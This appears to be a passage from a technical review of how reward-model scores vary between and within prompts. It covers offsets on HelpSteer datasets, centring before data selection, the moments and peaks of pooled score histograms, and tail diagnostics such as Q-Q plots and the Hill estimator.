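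The share depends on the prompts and on how the scores are transformed, as well as on the reward model. On the single-turn prompts of HelpSteer2, the six core models have shares of 0.28 to 0.45, well below their shares on all prompts, because long conversations add variation between prompts. Replacing scores with their ranks in the pool raises ArmoRM's HelpSteer2 share from 0.51 to 0.61, even though the order of the responses stays the same.

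The share of variance that lies between prompts also depends on where the responses come from. The table uses the two datasets' own responses. For a different experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sampled twelve new responses to each HelpSteer prompt from two small language models. They calculated how much weight to give each prompt's twelve-response mean relative to the average over all prompts, and got 0.96 to 0.98. Those weights imply that the variance between prompts was roughly two to four times the variance within them, or about 0.67 to 0.80 of the total. So someone who samples from one or two policies may well find that a larger share of the variance lies between prompts than the table suggests.

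Only one person rated each HelpSteer response, and rating noise adds to the within-prompt variance, which lowers the human share. Correcting for this noise gives a human share between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable one assumes a single rater to be. At the top of that range, the human share would be close to the models' share.

Noise can't explain the near-zero share on HelpSteer2, because several people rated each response and correcting for noise changes almost nothing. The same raters' complexity ratings have a share of 0.63, so they did record differences between prompts when they saw them. HelpSteer2's raters judged a prompt's two responses in sequence and may have graded each relative to the other, which could explain the near-zero share. HelpSteer's raters judged responses independently. But the two datasets also differ in their raters and in the source of their responses,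 and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski can't separate these causes.

### Scores under a generic prompt

The fixed-instruction columns show that the model mostly doesn't need to see the prompt for its scores to cluster by prompt. Responses to the same prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, and a reward model that reacts to any of these will give them similar scores. An offset can therefore come from what a prompt's responses have in common as well as from the prompt's own text.

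The prompt text still matters, because replacing it with the fixed instruction often changes which prompts score high, even though the shares are similar. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's mean score under its own text and its mean under the fixed instruction is between 0.01 and 0.20 for five of the six models, and 0.54 for Tulu 3. The correlation across prompts between mean scores and mean human ratings also drops, from 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts to between -0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction.

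So the difference between the two columns' shares isn't the share of the variance that the prompt causes. "Please respond." followed by a detailed answer about tax law is also an unusual input for a reward model, and this may explain some of the clustering under that instruction.

Length turned out to explain little. Removing the effect of response length changes the six shares on HelpSteer2 by at most 0.05.

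### Predicting a prompt's mean from its text

In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested whether a new prompt's mean score can be predicted from the prompt itself, which would be impossible if offsets were assigned to prompts at random. Their design was close to the one described above. They took 1,000 prompts each from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of five language models at temperature 1, and averaged the scores. They used an off-the-shelf embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts the mean score as a weighted sum of these numbers, on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half.

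For the reward model OpenAssistant-RM, the probe predicted mean scores with an $R^2$ of 0.46 to 0.59, depending on which language model wrote the responses. Part of this comes from telling the four categories apart. $R^2$ was 0.19 to 0.34 within mathematics alone and 0.39 to 0.49 within general chat. Two other reward models were less predictable, with an overall $R^2$ of 0.29 to 0.45 and 0.22 to 0.44. For one of them, on mathematics prompts answered by Llama 3.1 8B, the probe did worse than always guessing the average.

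All three reward models were trained with the Bradley-Terry objective, so the loss did not make their prompt means predictable. Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations for the predictability, which they call speculation. Training sets contain many prompts with only a few responses each, which may push the network towards one scale for all prompts. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt.

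Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a similar probe on HelpSteer2 and explained only 7% to 31% of the variance for their six models. The two results may be closer than they look, because no probe can predict sampling noise. If the between-prompt share is 0.5, this noise makes up a third of the variance in the sample means with two responses per prompt, but only 3% with 32. The HelpSteer2 probe was also trained on far fewer prompts.

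Other tests support the same conclusion. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reworded each prompt three times without changing the response, and the response's score moved by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average. Replacing the prompt with an unrelated one lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. The score evidently depends much more on what the prompt asks for than on how it is worded.

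A network's offsets can therefore be quite systematic even though the loss doesn't identify them, but they still aren't fully determined. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the same 0.6-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model with five random seeds, and its share on HelpSteer2 ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Correlating the prompt means of two of these models would be a more direct test, since the share can also change with the within-prompt spread.

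An offset can be predictable without being meaningful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts at the median length. For all seventeen models they scored, the mean score was 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations lower for responses to the longer prompts, while the human ratings hardly differed. A probe could easily learn that pattern, but subtracting 0.3 from the scores for every long prompt wouldn't reflect how good the answers are.

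The routing experiment by Hasanaliyev and colleagues gives some evidence that the probe picks up more than offsets. They fitted one probe per language model and sent each new prompt to the model with the highest predicted score, after a penalty for cost. The offset is the same for every model that answers a given prompt, so it cancels from this comparison. Routing still gave a better trade-off between reward and cost than sending every prompt to one model. The probes must therefore be at least partly predicting how well a particular language model handles a particular prompt, as the reward model judges it. They collected no human ratings for this experiment, so it doesn't show that people would agree with the reward model.

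### Noise or information

Whether a prompt's mean score carries information doesn't matter for best-of-n, which compares responses to a single prompt, but it does matter for filtering a training set, where responses to different prompts are ranked together.

The correlation between mean scores and mean ratings on HelpSteer can overstate how informative the mean scores are, because both means come from the same four responses. A model that recognises good responses would produce such a correlation even if prompts didn't differ. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the mean score of two responses with the mean rating of the other two, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. The mean ratings of the two halves have a correlation of only 0.38, so the models come fairly close to what the noisy ratings allow. The usual adjustment for that noise raises the models' correlations to about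 0.36 to 0.50, so typical response quality accounts for roughly 13% to 25% of the variance in these mean scores. The rest is a mixture of sampling noise and offsets unrelated to rated quality.

On HelpSteer2, the same comparison gives correlations within 0.08 of zero, as expected if the ratings have no prompt-level component to predict.

#### Centring before selection

In their main test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled the 1,512 HelpSteer responses and kept the 454 with the highest raw scores. These responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on the 0 to 4 scale, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. They then centred each score by subtracting the average score of the twelve new responses to the same prompt, mentioned earlier, and selected again.

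Average helpfulness fell for all six models, by 0.07 points for DPA and 0.33 for Skywork V2. For Skywork V2, centring replaced half of the selected responses. The new responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced, which accounts for the drop ($0.5 \times 0.66 = 0.33$). This removed about three quarters of the model's advantage over random choice. Centring selected fewer responses from prompts with mostly good responses and more from prompts with mostly poor ones, because a mediocre response scores well above its prompt's average when the other responses are poor.

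Some of this loss could come from a poor estimate of the mean. The new responses were two to three times as long as the rated ones and came from different language models. Using only the six from Qwen3-1.7B made the loss larger for every model. But raising the number of reference responses from twelve to eighteen changed the loss by at most 0.035, so sampling noise isn't the main cause. When they used one half of the prompts to choose what fraction of the mean to subtract on the other half, the best fraction was zero in all but one case, where it was 0.1.

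They also fitted a regression that could weight a prompt's mean and a response's distance from that mean separately. Compared with raw scores, it changed the selected quality by at most 0.018 in either direction. So on this dataset, the raw score weights the two about as well as a linear formula can.

The effect also appeared on two other tasks, though less evenly. On a test of whether responses follow explicit formatting instructions, centring lowered the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On news summaries, it lowered the share of key facts covered for five models, two of them by less than one percentage point, and barely changed it for ArmoRM.

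In a preliminary experiment on the quality of the selected data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one small language model on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by centred scores. Judges found no difference between the two models, but the evaluation was too noisy to show that the filters are equivalent.

#### When ratings have no prompt-level part

HelpSteer is a favourable case for raw scores because about a quarter of the variance in its ratings lies between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also measured how well scores track helpfulness ratings over the whole pool, before and after subtracting from each score the mean score of the other responses to the same prompt.

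| Reward model | HelpSteer, raw | HelpSteer, centred | HelpSteer2, raw | HelpSteer2, centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama) | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ArmoRM | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| URM | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| DPA | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The entries are rank correlations. On HelpSteer, centring lowers all of them by 0.08 to 0.15. On HelpSteer2, it slightly raises four of the six, including those for all three models trained on comparisons, even though the prompt mean for each response is estimated from only one other response. This is consistent with prompt means being mostly noise when the ratings have no prompt-level part. However, selecting the top 30% of HelpSteer2 responses by raw score still gave an average rating 0.01 to 0.24 points higher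 than selecting them by centred score.

The same reward model's offsets can thus be useful on one dataset and useless on another, depending on whether the quality of interest varies between prompts. If it does, the offsets contain some of that variation, mixed with much else.

#### Training on correct means

The training experiments in the previous section show that a model can learn the useful part. The result at 0.6 billion parameters was similar to that at 1.7 billion. Training on correct prompt means raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.095 points compared with training without means, and by 0.122 points compared with training on shuffled means.

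The gain also appeared when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested on HelpSteer. Correct means beat shuffled means by 0.078 points at the larger size. HelpSteer2's ratings have a between-prompt share near zero, but the mean rating still varies between pairs because, by chance, some contain two good responses and others two bad ones. The correct mean distinguishes these pairs, so the model can learn what a good response looks like in absolute terms and use this on a dataset where prompts do differ.

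A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs did worse still, 0.180 points below the model with correct means. The missing means explain only part of that gap, because a regression model that learned only the rating difference within each pair also lacked information about means but was only 0.060 points behind.

Another approach is to train for comparable scores from the start. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model that learns satisfaction levels from real conversations, using one scale for all prompts. It reports that the model's scores separate good from bad responses across different prompts better than those of conventional reward models. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test on HelpSteer, the model selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six core models, and centring lowered that average by 0.165 points. On that dataset, at least, training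 for comparability gave no visible advantage over pairwise training, which leaves each prompt's offset unconstrained.

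## Reading a pooled histogram as a mixture of prompts

Pooling scores from many prompts is like picking a prompt and then picking one of its responses. The resulting distribution is a mixture, and its shape depends on the mean, spread and shape of each prompt's scores. The pooled scores can be strongly skewed or have several peaks even if each prompt's scores are Gaussian. They can also look Gaussian when no individual prompt's scores are.

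This makes pooled histograms easy to misread. The *RewardBench* paper (2024) plots the pooled scores of dozens of reward models. It says that a classifier-style reward model's scores should in principle be close to a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but normally are not. Offsets and unequal scales across prompts could cause this mismatch by themselves.

### Moments of the mixture

Let $m$ be the pooled mean, which is the average of the prompt means $\mu_x$, and let $\delta_x = \mu_x - m$. Any score is then $m + \delta_x + e$, where $e$ is the response's deviation from its own prompt's mean. The third moment of the pool is the average of

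$$(\delta_x + e)^3 = \delta_x^3 + 3\delta_x^2 e + 3\delta_x e^2 + e^3.$$

If we average over one prompt's responses, the term in $e$ vanishes, $e^2$ becomes $\sigma_x^2$, and $e^3$ vanishes too if the prompt is Gaussian. The same steps work for the other powers. Averaging over prompts then gives

$$\begin{aligned}
M_2 &= \mathrm{E}[\delta_x^2] + \mathrm{E}[\sigma_x^2],\\
M_3 &= \mathrm{E}[\delta_x^3] + 3\,\mathrm{E}[\delta_x\sigma_x^2],\\
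M_4 &= \mathrm{E}[\delta_x^4] + 6\,\mathrm{E}[\delta_x^2\sigma_x^2] + 3\,\mathrm{E}[\sigma_x^4].
\end{aligned}$$

$M_2$ is the pooled variance. The skew is $M_3/M_2^{3/2}$, which is negative if the longer tail is on the low side, and the kurtosis is $M_4/M_2^2$, which grows with the weight of extreme scores. A Gaussian has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. If the scores within each prompt $x$ have skew $\gamma_x$ and kurtosis $\kappa_x$, $M_3$ gains a term $\mathrm{E}[\gamma_x\sigma_x^3]$, $M_4$ gains $4\,\mathrm{E}[\delta_x\gamma_x\sigma_x^3]$, and $\kappa_x$ replaces the 3 inside the last average.

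For prompts A, B and C in equal numbers, the pooled mean is 0. The table shows what each prompt contributes.

| Prompt | Mean | Variance | To $M_2$ | To $M_3$ | To $M_4$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.0 |
| C | -1.5 | 4 | 6.25 | -21.4 | 107.1 |
| Average | 0 | 1.75 | 3.25 | -5.6 | 39.6 |

As before, the pooled variance is 3.25 and the between-prompt share is 0.46. The pooled scores have a skew of -0.96 and a kurtosis of 3.7, although the scores for each prompt are exactly Gaussian. Prompt C alone accounts for 90% of the fourth moment, so the pool's kurtosis mostly reflects that prompt.

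The pooled spread also overstates how much competing responses differ. The mean squared score difference is 6.5 between two random draws from the pool, but only 3.5 on average between two responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues, who also give each prompt its own Gaussian, argue for comparing responses across prompts because the differences are larger and therefore easier to judge.

### Skew that pairwise training cannot detect

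The means in the example are symmetric around zero, so $\mathrm{E}[\delta_x^3]$ is zero and the skew comes entirely from $3\,\mathrm{E}[\delta_x\sigma_x^2]$. This term is negative because the prompt with the lowest mean has the widest spread. Subtracting 3 from every score of A and adding 3 to every score of C swaps their means without changing the Bradley-Terry loss on any pair of responses to the same prompt. The skew becomes +0.96, but the variance, the between-prompt share and the kurtosis stay the same.

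The swap raises the share of the pool scoring above 3 from 0.5% to 7.6%. A Gaussian with the pool's mean and variance would put 4.8% above 3 both before and after the swap.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that offsets can not only flip the skew but also give the between-prompt share any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Setting all three means to zero makes the share 0, and multiplying them by ten makes it 98.8%. With offsets that large, the histogram has nearly the same shape as the distribution of the prompt means, and the responses to any one prompt hardly affect it.

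### What centring leaves behind

Centring each prompt sets every $\delta_x$ to zero. The skew of the three-prompt pool disappears, and the variance falls to 1.75, the average within-prompt variance. But the kurtosis rises from 3.7 to 5.6. For centred Gaussian prompts the formula reduces to

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{3\,\mathrm{E}[\sigma_x^4]}{\big(\mathrm{E}[\sigma_x^2]\big)^2} = 3\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma_x^2)}{\big(\mathrm{E}[\sigma_x^2]\big)^2}\right).$$

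This equals 3 only if all prompts have the same variance; otherwise it is greater than 3. Scores for responses to A cluster near zero and scores for responses to C spread far to both sides, so the pool has a sharper peak and longer tails than a Gaussian with the same variance. The differences between the prompt means had partly hidden this shape by widening the middle of the histogram.

A few prompts with widely spread scores can greatly raise the kurtosis of a pooled histogram. *Evaluating Gaussianity of heterogeneous fractional Brownian motion* (2025), a paper on random motion, calculates the kurtosis of a mixture of two centred Gaussians. If one has ten times the variance of the other, the kurtosis can reach about 9, with the maximum when one draw in eleven comes from the wider Gaussian. A reward file would give that result if 9% of its prompts had about three times the usual standard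 deviation.

A pooled histogram can have high kurtosis without having the kind of heavy tail that matters for Goodhart's law. If the pool combines finitely many prompts with Gaussian scores, its far tail eventually falls as fast as that of the widest prompt, so it is still light. With a continuous range of scales, the tail can be heavier than any Gaussian's. If the variances $\sigma_x^2$ follow an exponential distribution across prompts, the centred pool is exactly a Laplace distribution. If their reciprocals follow a gamma distribution, the centred pool is a Student t distribution, which has a heavy tail.

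The difference matters for best-of-n. In the analysis by Gui, Shao and colleagues in *Whether or Where?*, the gain in true reward levels off with Laplace errors but not with Gaussian ones. Someone who fitted the error distribution to a pool could therefore predict a plateau for prompts where none will occur.

Before centring, means and scales can also vary together. Javed (2026), in *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures*, analyses mixtures in which a single random quantity shifts the mean and scales the variance of a Gaussian. Such mixtures can have skew, heavy tails and several peaks even though each component is Gaussian, and gamma-distributed variances give asymmetric variants of the Laplace distribution. Means and scales could easily be linked in reward scores too, for example if hard prompts have both low means and a wide range of response quality.

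### Standardized prompts with different shapes

Dividing each centred score by its prompt's standard deviation removes the mixture of scales. In the three-prompt example, A, B and C have the same shape, so this gives them the same distribution, and the pool is a Gaussian with variance 1. In general, the skew of a standardized pool is the average of the prompts' skews, and its kurtosis is the average of their kurtoses. If half the prompts have a skew of -1 and half have +1, the pool has a skew of 0 even though every prompt is skewed.

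The score distributions of real prompts seem to differ in shape. Aouad and colleagues chose four test prompts without looking at their rewards, scored 8,192 responses to each with their gold reward model, and standardized the scores within each prompt. They then plotted the sorted scores against the values expected from a Gaussian. Gaussian scores would fall on a straight line, but these departed from it even though standardizing had matched their mean and variance to the Gaussian's. Four prompts are too few to tell how common this is, but each distribution is based on thousands of responses.

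A model in Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, helps explain why. They write the score as

$$r(x,y) = s_x\,u(x,y) + d_x + \eta(x,y),$$

where $u$ is a whole number giving the response's quality class, $s_x$ and $d_x$ are a scale and a shift for the prompt, and $\eta$ is the reward model's error. Standardizing removes $s_x$ and $d_x$. It can't remove differences in how many quality classes a prompt has, or in how often the policy produces each one.

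Take two arithmetic problems on which right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, with negligible error. The policy solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second 10%.

| Problem | Right answer, standardized | Wrong answer, standardized | Skew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved 90% of the time | 0.33 | -3 | -2.7 |
| Solved 10% of the time | 3 | -0.33 | 2.7 |

The raw pool has two clusters, but the standardized pool has four clusters and a skew of 0. Here the raw scores were already comparable across prompts, and standardizing gave two equally good answers very different scores.

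Actual clusters are rarely this tight. Viswanathan and colleagues asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, a question with several correct answers. One Skywork model gave correct names scores as far apart as -1.3 and -19.3, and it gave one wrong name -18.8.

### Bell-shaped pools of non-Gaussian prompts

Offsets can also make a pool look more Gaussian than its prompts. Suppose every prompt has the same standard deviation, skew $\gamma$ and kurtosis $\kappa$, and the prompt means follow a Gaussian. If $b$ is the between-prompt share, the moment formulas give

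$$\text{pooled skew} = \gamma\,(1-b)^{3/2}, \qquad \text{pooled kurtosis} - 3 = (\kappa - 3)(1-b)^2.$$

At a share of 0.5, the pooled scores have about 35% of the within-prompt skew and 25% of the within-prompt excess kurtosis. At 0.64, the highest share among the six core models on HelpSteer2, a within-prompt skew of -1 would appear as -0.22, which most people would not notice in a histogram.

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) samples responses to a prompt one at a time and stops when another is unlikely to be worth the extra computation. It decides when to stop by assuming that the prompt's scores are Gaussian with an unknown mean and variance. The paper supports this assumption with histograms of scores pooled over many prompts, which are roughly bell-shaped for both correct and incorrect responses. It also cautions that pooling can hide the patterns of single prompts, and shows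 one prompt with mostly high scores and a few very low ones. The method limits the influence of such low scores, which seems wise because the assumption is about single prompts and the pooled histograms are only weak evidence for it.

Splitting a pool by correctness can also introduce prompt offsets, because easy prompts supply most of the correct responses. Suppose a reward model gives every response to an easy prompt a score of 2 and every response to a hard prompt a score of 0, regardless of correctness. If the policy is right 90% of the time on the easy prompt and 10% on the hard one, correct responses average 1.8 and incorrect ones 0.2. The two histograms would make the reward model look useful, though it would be useless for best-of-n. Comparing correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt avoids the problem.

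### Peaks that offsets create or hide

Two groups of prompts with different offsets can produce the same two-peaked histogram as a mix of good and bad responses. If the scores for two prompts are Gaussian with equal standard deviations, and each prompt has the same number of responses, the pooled histogram has two peaks when the means are more than two standard deviations apart. Pairwise training does not constrain the distance between the means, so an offset can create or remove the second peak.

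The condition for unequal scales is more complicated. Let $d$ be the distance between the means in units of the first prompt's standard deviation, and let $v$ be the second prompt's variance divided by the first's. *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* shows that two peaks require

$$d^4 v + 2d^2(v-2)(v+1)(2v-1) \ge 27v(v-1)^2.$$

When $v = 1$, this reduces to the rule of two standard deviations. For A and C, $v$ is 16 and the threshold for $d$ is about 2.6, or 1.3 in score units. Their means are 3 apart, so two peaks are possible. Whether both appear also depends on the proportions. According to *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (2017), two well-separated components give two peaks unless one of them supplies almost all of the data.

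With equal numbers of responses, prompts A and C give two peaks, a tall one near 1.5 and a low one near -1.5. Adding prompt B, whose scores centre on 0, fills the gap between them. The low peak disappears, and the histogram has one obvious peak at 1.5 with a shelf to its left. Three prompts can therefore look like one group with a long lower tail.

In one dimension, a mixture of $k$ Gaussians has at most $k$ peaks even if their variances differ, as *On Mixtures of Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Densities* (2026) recounts. This bound is little help with thousands of prompts, but it is useful for a single prompt. A single Gaussian has one peak, so any clear second peak must come from the responses.

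*Sample, Don't Search* reports such peaks in the scores of 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school mathematics problems. Two Gaussians with different means and variances described each problem's scores, and the pattern appeared with all three reward models tested. The paper suggests that the Bradley-Terry objective may cause it by pushing the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart. For mathematics problems, a mix of right and wrong answers seems at least as likely an explanation, and both could be true.

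Pooling can erase these peaks. Suppose each prompt has two equally common clusters whose centres are 4 apart, each with a standard deviation of 1, so every prompt has two clear peaks. If the offsets follow a Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$, each cluster has a pooled standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$. The two peaks merge once $2\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$ reaches 4, at $\tau \approx 1.73$. Centring each prompt would restore the two peaks in this case, because the clusters have the same proportions in every prompt.

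### Changing the mix of prompts

A pooled histogram also depends on how many responses come from each kind of prompt. The table uses the same reward model, policy and three kinds of prompt throughout, and changes only the proportion of responses from each kind.

| Share of A, B, C | Mean | Standard deviation | Between-prompt share | Skew | Kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.75 | 1.36 | 54% | -1.59 | 6.4 |
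| one third each | 0 | 1.80 | 46% | -0.96 | 3.7 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | -0.75 | 1.93 | 27% | -0.49 | 3.0 |

The kurtosis is highest when C is rare, because its widely spread scores then stand out from the narrowly spread majority. When C makes up 60% of the pool, the kurtosis is almost exactly that of a Gaussian, although the pool is still noticeably skewed. The responses to each prompt are the same in the first and last rows, but someone comparing the two rows might conclude that the policy had deteriorated and stopped producing outliers.

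Mean scores also shift with the prompt mix in real datasets. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the HelpSteer2 validation prompts at the median length, the mean score was 0.21 to 0.73 standard deviations lower on the longer half, which consists largely of conversations with several turns. Two splits by topic moved the mean by less than 0.15 standard deviations, so some changes in the mix have little effect.

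They also set a score threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. It kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but on HelpSteer2 it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. A threshold chosen on one pool can therefore keep far more responses than intended on another. The prompts may account for only part of this increase, because the responses in the two datasets come from different sources.

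The mix of prompts can also affect comparisons between policies. In another test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski randomly assigned each of five small language models one of four subsets of prompts and ranked the models by mean score. Over twenty assignments, the ranking differed from the one on the full set of prompts between 0 and 12 times, depending on the reward model. Centring the scores did not clearly change how well the ranking agreed with that of a 70-billion-parameter judge.

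### Uses of a pooled histogram

With its prompts, policy and number of responses per prompt stated, a pooled histogram can support some conclusions:

- It shows what fraction of this response set a single threshold would keep. Offsets affect that decision, so the histogram should include them.
- Its variance is an upper limit on the average within-prompt variance.
- If two policies answer the same prompts equally often, the difference between their pooled means is free of offsets. The difference between their medians, or between the fractions above a threshold, isn't.
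- Repeating the measurement with the same prompts, policy and reward model should give nearly the same histogram. A clear change suggests a fault in the scoring, such as a missing end-of-text marker.

Without the prompt identifiers, it can't support others:

- The skew, tail or number of peaks for a typical prompt, which require tests on that prompt's own scores.
- The gain from best-of-n, which depends on the spread and shape within each prompt.
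- A ranking of two reward models by how Gaussian their scores look, since offsets alone can reverse it.

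## Checking the shape and tails of scores within one prompt

Estimating the skew, peaks and tail of one prompt's scores takes far more responses than estimating their mean or standard deviation. The table shows what to expect from Gaussian scores at different sample sizes.

| Responses to the prompt | Standard error of the skew | Scores expected above 3 standard deviations | Scores in the top 1% |
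| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 6.7 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 13.5 | 100 |

With 32 responses, chance alone often produces a skew of 0.4 in either direction. A thousand responses are enough to estimate the skew accurately, but they include only one or two scores in the far tail. How far into the tail one needs to look depends on how the scores will be used. Best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of the distribution, so a sample several times larger than n is enough to cover it.

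### Histograms and Q-Q plots

A histogram of one prompt's scores is the simplest way to look for separate peaks. With 1,000 Gaussian scores and bins half a standard deviation wide, each of the two middle bins holds about 190 scores, give or take 12, so a dip of 60 scores would be real. With 32 responses, those bins hold about 6 scores each, give or take 2, and most dips are due to chance. A kernel density estimate gives a smoother curve by replacing each score with a small Gaussian bump and adding up the bumps. With either method, a real peak should remain when the bin or bump width changes, and should appear in both halves of a randomly split sample.

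Plotting the logarithm of the counts makes the tail easier to see. A Gaussian tail then curves downwards like a parabola, an exponential tail follows a straight line, and a heavy tail flattens out.

A quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot compares the whole distribution with a Gaussian:

1. Subtract the prompt's mean from each of its $k$ scores and divide by the prompt's standard deviation.
2. Sort the results from lowest to highest.
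3. For the $i$-th result, find the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability $(i-0.5)/k$.
4. Plot the $i$-th result against that value.

Gaussian scores lie close to the diagonal. A long lower tail puts the points below the diagonal at both ends, and a long upper tail puts them above it at both ends. If both tails are longer than a Gaussian's, the points fall below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right. Plots for different prompts are directly comparable because the first step removes each prompt's offset and scale.

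The last few points on a Q-Q plot should be interpreted cautiously. If the scores follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, the highest of 1,000 scores should lie near 4.9, well above the Gaussian value of 3.3. With 32 responses, the two values are 2.5 and 2.2, but the highest of 32 Gaussian draws varies by about 0.5 from sample to sample, so a Q-Q plot of 32 scores can't distinguish a Laplace distribution from a Gaussian.

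A heavy tail is one that falls more slowly than any exponential, so it also helps to compare the upper half of the scores with an exponential distribution. The steps are the same, except that step 3 uses exponential values. The plot is then straight for an exponential tail, bends downwards for a lighter one, and keeps getting steeper for a heavy one.

### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator measures how fast an upper tail falls, on the assumption that it follows a power law. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, write $r_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th highest, and average the logarithms of the top $m$ scores relative to the next one:

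$$H_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{r_{(i)}}{r_{(m+1)}}.$$

If the chance of a score above $r$ falls as $r^{-a}$, then $H_m$ estimates $1/a$, with a standard error of about $H_m/\sqrt{m}$. $H_m$ is usually plotted for many values of $m$. A power law gives a level stretch, while for a lighter tail the estimate keeps falling as $m$ gets smaller. The table shows the values expected in a very large sample. The Student t distribution here has three degrees of freedom, so its true $1/a$ is 1/3.

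| Scores used | Gaussian, mean 0 | Laplace, mean 0 | Student t, mean 0 | Gaussian, mean 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 5% | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Top 1% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

With 1,000 responses, the top 1% contains only ten scores, and the standard error of the tail estimate is about a third of the estimate itself. The estimates for a Gaussian (0.13 ± 0.04) and a Laplace distribution (0.21 ± 0.07) therefore overlap, and telling them apart takes about 10,000 responses. Identifying a Student t distribution takes fewer.

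The last column shows a problem specific to reward scores. The estimator uses ratios of scores, so multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't affect it, but adding one does. Both Gaussian columns have a standard deviation of 1 and differ only in an offset of 5. An offset of -1 would raise the top-5% estimate to 0.45, higher than the Student t distribution's. Pairwise training doesn't determine the offset, so a Hill estimate from raw scores is partly arbitrary. Centring each prompt's scores first makes estimates comparable between prompts. A single estimate still isn't meaningful by itself, so the trend as $m$ shrinks is better evidence than the level.

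### Shapes reported for single prompts

*AdaBoN* has the widest survey of histograms of reward scores for single prompts. It covers every pairing of four language models and three reward models, on prompts from three public datasets of chat and safety requests. Most distributions were smooth with a few peaks, and some were skewed.

The same paper also indirectly tests the Gaussian assumption. Its method draws 90 responses to each of five prompts, estimates each prompt's score distribution, and uses the estimates to decide which prompts should get the remaining samples. In 29 of the 36 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset, kernel density estimates led to better decisions than either a fitted Gaussian or a fitted skewed Gaussian. They often raised the rate of beating an equal split by only one to three percentage points over the plain Gaussian. For Qwen2.5-7B on one chat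 dataset, the gain was seven points with one reward model and nine with another. A Gaussian is therefore often, but not always, a tolerable approximation. Wan and colleagues likewise present a prompt with nearly Gaussian scores as the common case, and their prompt with very low outliers as an occasional one.

The two-peaked histograms for grade-school math problems in *Sample, Don't Search* each show the scores of 1,024 responses from one 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, scored by the matching reward model. That is enough data to establish two peaks but not to show that each cluster has a Gaussian tail, because only one or two responses per problem should fall beyond three standard deviations. The paper suggests that the clusters are Gaussian because a network's output is a sum of many terms. That argument is weak, since the terms depend on one another and the same reasoning would imply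 a single Gaussian for the whole prompt.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, looked at the upper tail separately for harder mathematics. They had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write the first 100 tokens of an answer to a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, then sampled 5,000 completions and scored them with a Skywork reward model. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the top 20% closely followed a Gaussian tail. In their two main examples, the Q-Q plots had an $R^2$ of 0.985 and 0.971 against a Gaussian fitted to all scores, and 0.996 and 0.999 when they fitted only the top 20%. Nine more beginnings showed the same pattern, some with several peaks in the bulk.

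Any two sorted lists rise together, so $R^2$ can be near 1 even if the tail isn't Gaussian. If the top 20% of scores had followed an exponential tail, their squared correlation with the Gaussian values would still have been about 0.98. The reported values are higher than that, so they favour a Gaussian tail over an exponential one, at least within the range that 5,000 samples cover.

Li and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the tail using the top 10% of scores. They multiply the standard deviation of those scores by 2.43 to get the Gaussian's standard deviation $\sigma$, then subtract $1.755\sigma$ from the mean of those scores to get its mean $\mu$. If the top 10% average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then $\sigma$ is 1.22 and $\mu$ is 0.87. These values can differ a lot from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores.

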